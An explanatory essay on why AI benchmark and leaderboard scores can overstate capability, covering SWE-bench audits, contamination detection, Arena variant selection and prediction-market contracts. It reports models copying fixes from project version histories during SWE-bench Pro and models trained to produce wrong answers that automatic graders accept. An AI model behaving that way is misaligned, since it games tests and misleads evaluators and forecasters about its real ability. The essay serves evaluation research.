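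A model can benefit from having memorised only part of an answer. One Django task has hidden tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, although the task description never mentions it. A good programmer working from the description would probably leave it out and fail. In its written reasoning on this task, GPT-5.2 mentioned an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", a detail OpenAI traces to Django's release notes. The model still had to write the code, but it already had the parameter name from its training data.

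A model can also combine recall with its own problem-solving in a single attempt. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a case where the model worked out, built and tested its own solution to a SWE-bench problem. At the end, the model seemed to recall the original fix and reproduced the helper functions from that fix exactly. It is hard to say whether that pass should count.

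### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In a SWE-bench task, the model sees the bug report and the code from before the repair. It writes a change, and the evaluator runs two sets of hidden tests on the result. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The other checks that everything else still works. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of them, with three developers per task, and kept 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the number of developers at 93. In the six months before the audit, the best score on those 500 tasks rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tests.

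The auditors examined the 138 tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad because they checked for things the task description didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had various other flaws.

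A single unstated function name made the tests too narrow for a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a solution that uses any other name crashes before the tests can check what it does. The auditors' example of tests that are too wide is a task from the mathematics library SymPy. The original pull request fixed three bugs, but the task description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that bug correctly and failed the tests for the other two.

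The auditors did not review tasks that o3 passed, which is where tests that accept bad solutions would mostly turn up. The audit is therefore good evidence about flaws that lower scores but provides very little about flaws that raise them.

### Where the ceiling lies

A score ceiling is the highest score a capable system can reach once faulty items are allowed for. Here 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, which is 16.4% of the full 500. If no system could honestly pass those 82, the ceiling would be

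$$1 - \frac{82}{500} = 83.6\%$$

The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, or 440 tasks. Only 418 tasks are outside the flawed group, so a system would have had to pass at least 22 flawed tasks to reach that score. On this reading, the forecasters overshot partly because they expected a score that skill alone could not produce. Opus 4.5's 80.9% would then be close to perfect, since its number of passes equals about 97% of the 418 sound tasks.

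Before the audit appeared, Epoch AI had estimated the error rate at 5 to 10%, which implies a maximum score between 90% and 95%. It doubted that bad questions had capped scores at 80%. The many models it had run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the tasks. Those runs predate a February 2026 upgrade to its scaffold that raised scores significantly, so a later count might well be higher.

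The 87% is weaker evidence against the 84% ceiling than it looks. A flawed task counts as solved even if a model passed it because it remembered a parameter name. Pooling many models also gives each task many chances to be passed by luck, as in the pass@k scoring that the survey's organisers rejected. But the figure does show that some flawed tasks can be passed. This is consistent with the auditors' description of them as "extremely difficult or impossible", and their sample included tasks that o3 had solved in some of its 64 runs.

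Later scores exceeded both estimates. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 gave 95.5% and 95%, and in July Anthropic reported 96.0% for Claude Opus 5. A system that scores 96.0% fails 20 tasks. Even if all 20 were among the 82 flawed tasks, it passed the other 62, or 76% of the tasks that were supposed to be nearly impossible. The corresponding minimum for Mythos Preview is 63%.

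One explanation is that the models memorized the answers. OpenAI first suspected contamination in its own models because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. But a strong programmer can also guess what maintainers would have named a function by studying the project's conventions, which is a real skill, though an odd one for a benchmark to reward. The engineers may also have misjudged some tasks as impossible. The scores don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that 84% was not a hard limit. A forecaster who had treated it as one and put the chance of a 90% score near zero would have been badly wrong within months.

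### How one score can hide both errors

Let $f$ be the share of tasks with tests that reject correct work, and $a$ the share of sound tasks that a system can solve unaided. Let $m$ be the chance that something it remembers rescues a sound task it would otherwise fail, and $g$ the share of flawed tasks that it passes for any reason. Its score is then

$$s = (1-f)\,[\,a + (1-a)\,m\,] + f g$$

With the audit's figure of $f = 0.164$, two imaginary systems can get practically the same score while differing by 12 points in the ability that people wanted to forecast. The first can solve 96.8% of sound tasks, remembers nothing and fails every flawed task, so it scores 80.9%. The second can solve only 85% of sound tasks, but it passes 40% of the remaining sound tasks and 30% of the flawed ones from memory, so it scores 81.0%.

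Contamination also raises scores more when tests are flawed. Having memorized the fix for a sound task doesn't help a model that could have solved it anyway. But even an excellent programmer would need to have seen the required name to pass the `edit_only` task. As models solve more of the sound tasks, more of any further rise in scores has to come from the flawed ones. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it. The reasoning is good, but estimating how much of the rise from 80.9% to 96.0% came from exposure depends on how well anyone can detect it.

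### Ways to detect contamination

The most direct method is to search the training data for the test, which usually only the developer can do. Anthropic deletes documents that contain five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. For longer items, it compares runs of 20 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) and drops any document that shares more than 40% of its runs with a test. These filters miss reworded test items, as well as pages that hold a useful detail, such as a release note, because they barely resemble the test item.

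For example, one AIME question asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a probability in lowest terms. Opus 4.5 made a small slip and got 27903/32768, which would give 60,671. It then wrote 237, the correct answer, which comes from the fraction 109/128. A program that checks only the final answer would have given it full marks.

A canary string is an arbitrary sequence of characters that a benchmark's creators put in its files so that developers can recognise them and leave them out of training. It works as long as everyone who copies the material keeps the string and every developer filters for it. For SWE-bench, a canary string can protect the published dataset but not the source material. Django's release notes, for example, were online before the benchmark existed, and nobody had a reason to mark them.

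Outsiders who can't search a model's training data can still look for contamination by questioning the model. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the task description, the original fix and the tests, and could use up to 15 turns to draw out details. Another model rated each reply for signs of contamination, and OpenAI also checked for cases where GPT-5 had revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks.

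OpenAI published one conversation per model but did not say how many tasks produced a strong result. In the most striking conversation, Gemini was given only a task's identifier and produced the gist of the description and the corrected line of code. Opus 4.5 recited a comment and some code from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, but the fix in that task deletes those lines, and a model taking the test can read them in the old code anyway. GPT-5.2 recalled the two new lines of a Django fix exactly but put them too early in the function, where they would block anyone logging in under a custom field such as an email address. So a model can recall the text of a fix without being able to pass with it, and a model that fails to recite a fix may still remember the one name it needs.

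Another check is to write new items that resemble the old ones and see whether scores fall. In 2024, researchers did this for GSM8K with a new set, GSM1k. Some models scored noticeably lower on the new problems, but the leading models' scores hardly fell. Anthropic used a similar method in 2026 for CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. Most of its questions and answers had appeared in the training data. Staff rewrote 100 items, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals.

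That is decent evidence that the models weren't reciting answers. But a model that has seen a chart discussed at length may still find new questions about it easier. The rewritten items could also have been slightly easier, and with 100 of them, a difference of a few points could be due to chance. Some benchmarks can't be checked this way. Anthropic found many images from MMMU-Pro, a set of illustrated exam questions, in its training data. It could write equivalent versions of only a few items, so it left the benchmark out of the report.

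For programming, DeepSWE offers a rough comparison. Its 113 tasks are written from scratch, so there is no public fix a model could have memorized. Anthropic lists results for four models on both DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro, which is harder than SWE-bench Verified but also takes its tasks from existing projects.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.2% | 68.8% |
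| Claude Fable 5 | 80.0% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 72.7% |

Fable 5 scores just under 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on both benchmarks, as one would expect if the newer model had really improved. But Fable 5 leads OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by about 15 points on the older tasks and trails it by 3 on the new ones. Contamination could produce this reversal, but so could differences in scaffolds or in the kinds of tasks, and a 3-point gap on 113 tasks could easily be chance.

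The last method is to compare results on items from before and after a model's training data ends. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place on 21 and 22 March, after Anthropic had collected almost all the data for Mythos 5. The model scored 99.8%, and Anthropic is confident that contamination played no part. This is about as free of contamination as a public test gets, but it has only six problems, and their difficulty varies from year to year. ArXivMath has more problems and adds new ones from research papers each month. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on those from March and April and Opus 5 on those from June, so anyone forecasting "the ArXivMath score" would have to specify which months count. SWE-bench Verified can't support this comparison because every task in it is older than every current model.

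### Correcting a contaminated score

The 2025 survey's contamination clause lets the resolver adjust a score, which assumes someone can work out by how much. The closest thing to a worked example is in the Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic had a Claude model compare every submitted solution with the original fix and estimate the probability that the submission came from memory. Matching comments or code counted as evidence, unless any competent programmer would have written the same thing. A simpler program looked for copied comments. If either check flagged any attempt by any model, Anthropic removed the task and recalculated the scores on the rest.

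At the setting Anthropic used for reference, this removed between 8% and 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which was 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, shrank by at most 3.5 points on any of them. The lead also remained at every other setting that left enough tasks to measure. Anthropic concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement. It was judging its own model, but it published results across the whole range of settings, including an unfavourable pattern. Adding the flagged tasks back lowered the older models' scores but left Mythos Preview's about level, as would happen if it had memorised some of the harder ones.

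The argument is fairly convincing about the gap between two models. A milestone forecast, though, depends on one model's score, and the method doesn't give a single answer for that. Suppose the filter flags 50 of the 500 tasks and a model that scored 93.9% passed them all. Removing the 50 gives 93.2%. Counting them as failures, on the theory that the model would have failed every one without its memory, gives 83.9%. The score without memorization could be lower still, because the filter checks for copied code and would probably miss a solution that is original apart from one remembered name.

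BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, gives a similarly wide range. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% on it. Some of the answers had leaked online, so Anthropic also ran the model without a search tool or its usual thinking step, and it scored 24.0%. In some of those runs the model reasoned its way to the answer at length. Counting only short responses gave 15.1%, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation. The model might have found many of the same answers by searching, so the fair score lies between 71.8%, if it would have found none of them, and 86.9%, if it would have found them all.

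These methods give a resolver a range, which is sometimes enough. On BrowseComp, a forecast of "at least 70%" is true anywhere in the range and a forecast of "at least 90%" is false, but the range doesn't settle a forecast of "at least 80%". Unfortunately, people tend to choose thresholds close to the scores they expect, because those make the most interesting questions. A resolver who adjusts a score near the threshold without a formula fixed in advance is choosing the outcome. It would be fairer to resolve the forecast using the published score and to publish the range next to it, so that nobody takes a Yes as proof of the ability.

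### The trouble with SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Scale AI had built it from larger code changes that often span several files, and 731 of its tasks are public. OpenAI's interrogation method found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

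In July OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the replacement benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. Any broken tasks the filter missed would add to that figure, since the reviewers examined only flagged tasks closely.

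The agents read the surrounding code, which helped them separate true gaps in a description from ambiguity that a programmer could resolve by reading the same code. Their count is therefore harder to attribute to strictness alone. Most of the faults were familiar, such as tests that require unstated details, but some tasks had tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers identified inadequate testing as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

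Thin tests raise scores even when a model has never seen the answer, so the ceiling calculation shouldn't count tasks with thin tests as broken. Without them, about 25% of the benchmark would be unpassable by the engineers' count and about 23% by the agents', which would put the ceiling at 75% or 77%. Claude Mythos 5 had already scored 80.3%, so by either count it must have passed at least about two dozen tasks that a correct solution should fail. As with SWE-bench Verified, the score alone can't show whether the model remembered the answers, guessed well or benefited from a mistake by the auditors.

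Models could also find the answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. Epoch AI guards against this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting all history from after the bug report and cutting off network access.

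Someone who took OpenAI's advice in February and forecast a score of around 80% on SWE-bench Pro would have seen the forecast come true in June, a month before the audit. OpenAI has since withdrawn that advice without naming a replacement.

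## How else can a score rise without the ability it is meant to show?

A developer can keep every test answer out of a model's training data and still publish a score that overstates what the model can do. The best-documented cases come from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a leaderboard with no stored answers to leak. It started in 2023 with academic backing. A visitor types in any request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Prediction markets use the resulting ranking to settle bets on which company has the best AI.

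### From votes to points

A simple count of wins would be unfair, because a win against a strong model means more than a win against a weak one. Arena instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players of video games. Each AI model $A$ gets a rating $R_A$, and leaving ties aside, the chance that a visitor prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

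A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes, and a 22-point lead about 53%. The ratings are estimates, and with few votes they are rough ones. For a model that faces evenly matched opponents with well-established ratings, the standard error after $n$ votes is approximately

$$\sigma \approx \frac{400}{\ln 10} \cdot \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum that Arena requires before listing a model.

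### Publishing the best of many tries

Suppose a developer privately submits $N$ versions of a model that are all equally good, with a true rating of $\mu$. Their measured ratings differ only by chance. If the developer publishes the highest, its expected value is

$$E[\max] = \mu + c_N\,\sigma, \qquad c_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. The multiplier $c_N$ is the expected highest of $N$ random draws from that curve. It is 0.56 for two versions and 2.0 for 27. The table converts it into Arena points.

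| Votes per version | Standard error | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | +6 | +17 | +22 | +25 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | +4 | +10 | +13 | +14 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | +2 | +5 | +7 | +8 |

Repeated submissions can affect a forecast with a threshold far more than these averages suggest. Suppose a model has a true rating of 1480 and the question is "will any model score 1500 by the end of the year?" A single submission with 1,000 votes has about a 3.5% chance of reaching 1500 by luck. With 27 submissions of the same true rating and 1,000 votes each, the chance that at least one reaches it is about 61%.

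*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 anonymous Meta models on the site shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The paper draws on about two million votes covering 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private models, the researchers collected 5,800 random battles in the first three months of 2025. They also found ten from Google and none from any academic laboratory. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this.

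They also tested this themselves by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied, correctly, that the gap between the two copies is ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlap. The margins were about plus or minus 20 points. If those are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is near 11, and two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who may choose which copy to publish can pick the one that scored higher by chance.

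The two sides disagreed much more about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated it and reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another, which are hard to reconcile. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of ratings. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. For measurement error alone, Arena's figure is much more believable, because ten variants would gain 100 points only if their ratings had a standard deviation of 65.

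Arena also pointed out that the bias shrinks as new votes arrive. If it keeps 1,000 votes from the private test and adds 2,000 fresh ones, a 22-point bias falls to about 7. This works for identical models. Real variants differ, and some appeal to voters more than others. Write $\tau$ for the standard deviation of their true Arena ratings. The published score then starts out $c_N\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$ above the average variant, and the part that survives any number of fresh votes is

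$$c_N\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

With 27 variants, $\sigma = 11$ and an assumed $\tau$ of 20, the initial advantage is 46 points, of which 35 are permanent. Arena regards the permanent part as a benefit because the site has helped the developer find its best model. The Decoder reported that Arena, in its first public response, said it was good to help models fit the preferences of millions of people. For a forecaster, the 35 points are real if the forecast is about which chatbot people like, but they may have nothing to do with reasoning or programming ability.

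Arena denied favouring anyone. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any provider could submit variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in. The April 2026 policy extends the mark, now called "preliminary", to any model that its developer tested anonymously before release, but the score needs only "enough" fresh votes to lose it. Developers may still test several variants and withdraw an anonymous model before its rating settles. Nobody has to publish the rejected variants' scores, although the paper's first recommendation was to require this.

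### A special version for the test

Meta's launch announcement for Llama 4 Maverick credited "an experimental chat version" of the model with an LMArena rating of 1417 (quoted in Willison, 2025). That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The version that people could download was a different model. In a statement on 8 April 2025, also quoted in Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to please human voters.

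LMArena released more than 2,000 of the battles. An update to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental model's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. AINews reported that the public version did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it. Meta told journalists that it experiments with many variants. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

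This error differs from lucky noise because more votes would not have fixed it. They would have measured the experimental model's popularity more precisely, but the public couldn't get that model. A forecast that "a Llama 4 model will score above 1400 by mid-April" would have come true on the basis of the launch announcement. Question writers can prevent this fairly easily by requiring that the tested model be the one the developer releases.

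Arena has adopted something close to that. A developer that offers a model on the site before its general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Developers may still choose the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, so they could ask for a chattier style without changing the model.

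### Training for the rater or the grader

A developer can also raise its score without a special version, by training its ordinary model on what the raters like. Arena sends visitors' requests to models through their developers' own servers, and it shares conversations from private tests with the developers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them.

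*The Leaderboard Illusion* measured the effect of training on Arena conversations by comparing versions of a model trained on the same total amount of material, with these conversations making up none, 30% or 70% of it. On ArenaHard, a set of requests taken from the site, the win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with the largest share, but there was little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed items and uses a language model as judge, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The paper cites a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the live leaderboard, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained specifically on Arena requests.

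The lack of improvement on other tasks is the more useful finding for forecasters, because a generally better model should have improved on those too. This kind of training raises the score steadily as developers collect more data, so a forecaster can answer a "highest score by date X" question correctly by extrapolating the trend and still be wrong about ability.

Automatic graders allow a similar gain. Suppose a system really solves a share $a$ of the tasks, and the grader wrongly accepts a share $g$ of its failures. Its score is

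$$s = a + (1-a)\,g$$

If a model solves 70% of tasks ($a = 0.70$) and the grader accepts 10% of its failures ($g = 0.10$), it scores 73%. If training rewards whatever the grader accepts, the model may learn to produce wrong answers that pass. An increase in $g$ to 0.40 would raise the score to 82% with no more tasks solved. This can happen without the developer intending it. Among models of similar ability, the top scorer will be the one whose failures the grader accepts most often. Estimating $g$ requires checking a sample of the accepted answers by a stricter method, and few resolution criteria provide for that.

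### Scores that nobody publishes

Developers also choose which results to announce. This matters when the criteria let the resolver use any leading benchmark, because a developer will announce the one on which its system crossed the line. A system with a 10% chance of crossing the line by luck on each of five independent tests has a 41% chance of crossing it on at least one. Hiding bad results makes no difference to a question about the top score on one named benchmark, because a low score can't reduce a maximum.

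Developers can also lower the reported score by withholding results, as some respondents to the 2025 survey expected for hacking tests. Selective reporting also affects forecasts, because a trend fitted to announced scores reflects only the results that developers were happy to show.

### Contracts settled on the leaderboard

The rules that prediction markets have written for Arena cover some matters carefully and neglect others. Polymarket will settle its market *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* with a single check of Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. The company whose model ranks first wins. If models tie for first, the higher score decides, using unrounded figures if necessary. If the scores are still equal, the company whose name comes first alphabetically wins, so Google would beat xAI. If the site is down at noon, the market waits for it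 to come back. Polymarket sends disputed results to a vote of holders of a particular crypto token, but these rules leave little to dispute.

The version for the end of 2025 was cruder. Under the rules reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, alphabetical order alone settled a tie in score. If two equally good models each have a standard error of 5 points, their ratings round to the same whole number about one time in eighteen. With the rounded scores that the leaderboard displays, alphabetical order could plausibly have determined who got paid.

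That contract also used the leaderboard with style control on, which means Arena estimates how much an answer's length and formatting affect votes and removes that effect from the ratings. The end-of-2026 contract has style control off. Polymarket ran both versions for the end of June 2026, with the same check time. *Which company has best AI model end of June*, with style control off, had about $5 million in trading and 7,380 traders, compared with about $1 million and 1,747 traders for *Which company has top AI model end of June*, which had it on. The titles are nearly the same, but a company could win one contract and lose the other. Far more money was traded on the version in which long, well-formatted answers can raise a company's rating. Style control is the better choice for anyone interested in ability, though it can't correct for charm or flattery.

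Ordering models by rank and then score picks the same winner as ordering them by score alone. Kalshi, a US exchange for such contracts, calls the ranking "Rank (UB)", for upper bound. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. The model with the highest score therefore always ranks first, and if others share that rank, score breaks the tie. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, a contract on a named model, also uses rank and then score, followed by the number of votes and then the earlier release date.

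The rank does matter in Kalshi's *TOPAI*, which pays if a company's model is first at 10 a.m. on any day before the deadline and doesn't count a tie. The contract can pay nothing even when the company has the highest score, because a rival's interval overlaps with its own. This is the only one of these contracts that requires a lead too large to be easily explained by noise. But daily checks give a company many chances to come first by luck, and read literally, the tie rule also excludes a company whose own two models share first place.

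The other contracts depend on the leaderboard at a single moment. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes how a Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model took the lead on the 21st. A contract settled on the leaderboard late on the 20th would have paid out on OpenAI, and one settled a day or two later would have paid out on Google. Chance alone can also put the weaker of two models ahead when the contract is settled. If the better model's true rating is 5 points higher and each measured rating has a standard error of 5 points, this happens about 24% of the time.

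Kalshi's coding contract, *CODINGMODEL*, uses a different leaderboard, LiveBench, which scores models on a range of tasks and regularly rewrites its questions. The contract pays on the company whose model has the highest "Coding Average" at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on the chosen date. Later revisions don't change the payout, even if LiveBench corrects a faulty question the next morning and the table has a new leader. Companies that tie for first split the payout. Polymarket's *Will Zai have the best AI model for coding*, about the same average at the end of 2025, checked the leaderboard at noon and used the alphabetical rule for ties, so the two exchanges' rules could produce different winners from the same leaderboard on the same day.

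A win by a company without a Kalshi contract is a more realistic worry than a tie. In Taiwan, 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported the standings in late August, four months before the December deadline. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 83.94. A model from Abacus.AI, which had no Kalshi contract, was fifth with 82.47. Abacus.AI had made it by further training Kimi K3, which was ninth with 81.45. If an unlisted company finishes first, all nine contracts expire worthless for the people who bought Yes.

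A panel of eight forecasters put the chance of that at 9.5%. By that estimate, the nine Yes prices should have added up to about 90 cents rather than a dollar. The panel gave Anthropic 35.0%, while traders were paying nearly 60 cents for it. Polymarket has handled late entrants differently. Accrue's *Will Company I have the top AI model on September 30?* lists a 2025 market outcome that appears to be a placeholder for a company not yet named.

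Kalshi's coding contract is about as precise as a forecast can be. Any two people who look at the right page at 10 a.m. will agree on the result, so it passes the clairvoyant test easily. But that precision does nothing to bring $C$, the criterion, closer to $E$, the capability. Kalshi blurred the two in *OAIGOOGLE* (2024), a contract it filed with US regulators in November 2024. The contract's official name refers to "the difference in capability" between the best OpenAI and Google models, and the contract settles on whether that difference is above or below some number of Elo points (Elo is an older rating system whose name stuck). A 20-point difference on Arena means that voters prefer one model's answers about 53% of the time. Kalshi could fairly have called this a difference in popularity, and the contract would settle the same way.

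### Trading on a release date

When a contract depends on one check, knowing that a strong model will come out the day before that check can be more useful than understanding AI. Developers' employees may know the release date. Some may also know roughly where the model will rank, because Arena sends the results of anonymous tests to the developer.

People have apparently traded on inside knowledge of release dates, though the evidence is mostly circumstantial. In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. It released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to The Information. OpenAI has also fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets, its first known dismissal of this kind, according to a *Wired* report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For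 Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company didn't disclose which trades the employee had made, so they may not have involved a release. According to the same report, the data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts around OpenAI events, including the release of GPT-5. It used signs such as the age of the account and the size of the bet, which a lucky newcomer could also show.

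OpenAI now explicitly bans such bets. When Semafor asked more than 100 companies and firms about their rules on prediction markets, few had any. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes the case against a Google engineer accused of using confidential company data to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket. The allegations concern data on trends rather than a model release. National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* explains that the offence in the United States is trading on information in breach of a duty to whoever supplied it. An employee who bets on a secret launch date could well fit that description.

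Kalshi's coding and leaderboard contracts set a position level of $25,000 per outcome for each member, which limits what an insider can gain. Insiders' trades tend to move the price towards the right answer, but that makes the price a poor standard for judging other forecasters, who may have assessed the models correctly and lost only because they didn't know the launch date.

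## How far do private and newly written tests protect a forecast?

Keeping a test unpublished makes it harder for models to learn the answers. But "private" can mean several arrangements, which differ in who sees the questions and who sees the answers.

| Who has the items | Example | What this prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | SWE-bench Verified | Nothing, though anyone can check the items | Models train on questions and answers |
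| The evaluator and a funder | 237 problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 | Models picking up answers from the web | The funder trains on the answers or tunes its models to them |
| The evaluator, with a developer seeing only the questions | The other 53 problems in those tiers | Training on the official answers | The developer works out its own answers |
| The evaluator, who sends the questions to developers' services | ARC Prize's semi-private tasks | Developers seeing the questions before the first test | Every test exposes the questions |
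| The evaluator, who runs the system offline | ARC Prize's private tasks | Any developer seeing the items | The evaluator's own staff leak them |

Most leading models run only on their developers' computers, so testing one means sending the developer the questions. ARC Prize requires "zero data retention" agreements, in which companies promise not to keep the tasks, but it acknowledges that some may still leak over time. It also turns off web search, because a model that looks up a task could leak it to the web. Epoch AI has been less strict. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a test that used the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems in the web apps of OpenAI, Google and xAI, with web search available. The 48 included 20 problems that Epoch AI otherwise withholds from OpenAI.

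A developer that has a question without its answer can still train on it. The developer could pay someone to solve the problem, or run a strong model many times and take the most common answer. This would be expensive for a FrontierMath problem that takes a specialist weeks, but cheap for ARC Prize's puzzles, since ordinary people solve about two thirds of them.

If a developer lets others download a model, an evaluator can test it without sending questions to the developer. Epoch AI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through a separate hosting company, Fireworks, to protect the FrontierMath questions, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch AI scored only a random sample of 100 of the 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3, which made the standard error about 1.7 times as large as in a full run.

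### ARC Prize's three sets

A task in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* lists 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets (public, semi-private and private) of 120 tasks each. Anyone can use the public set. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set and publishes the scores on its leaderboard. It saves the private set for the final scoring of its contest, in which people enter systems that run without contacting a developer's service. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this set "theoretically free from leakage".

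ARC Prize tested candidate tasks on more than 400 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people solved within two attempts. It then matched the three sets for difficulty, so a system that hasn't overfitted should get scores within about a point of each other on all three. A public score far above the semi-private one therefore suggests that the developer tuned its model to the public tasks. ARC Prize also tracks this gap over time, because a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked too. But the gap also narrows when both scores approach 100%, and a model that had memorised both sets equally well would show no gap.

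Chance can produce much larger differences than one point. When the makers of an open-source system ask for verification, ARC Prize accepts an ARC-AGI-2 score only if the public and semi-private results are within 3 points of each other. Suppose a system can solve half of all such tasks. With 120 tasks in each set, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{120}} \approx 0.065$$

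or 6.5 points. An honest system would then miss the 3-point band about 65% of the time, or somewhat less often if the matching makes the sets more alike than random samples. A forecast that requires a verified score from such a system could fail for this reason alone.

The private set is the best protected, but it can't be used to test the models that most forecasts are about, because their developers don't hand them over. In the 2025 contest, ARC Prize offered a Grand Prize for reaching 85% on the private set, and winners had to publish their code. A forecast that somebody would win the prize was well protected against contamination, but it was only about open systems. A commercial model could have passed 85% on the semi-private set without affecting the outcome.

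### Who could see FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems. On 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's score of about 25%, Epoch AI added a footnote to the benchmark's paper thanking OpenAI for its support. According to The Decoder, most of the more than 60 mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed that only Epoch AI would use them.

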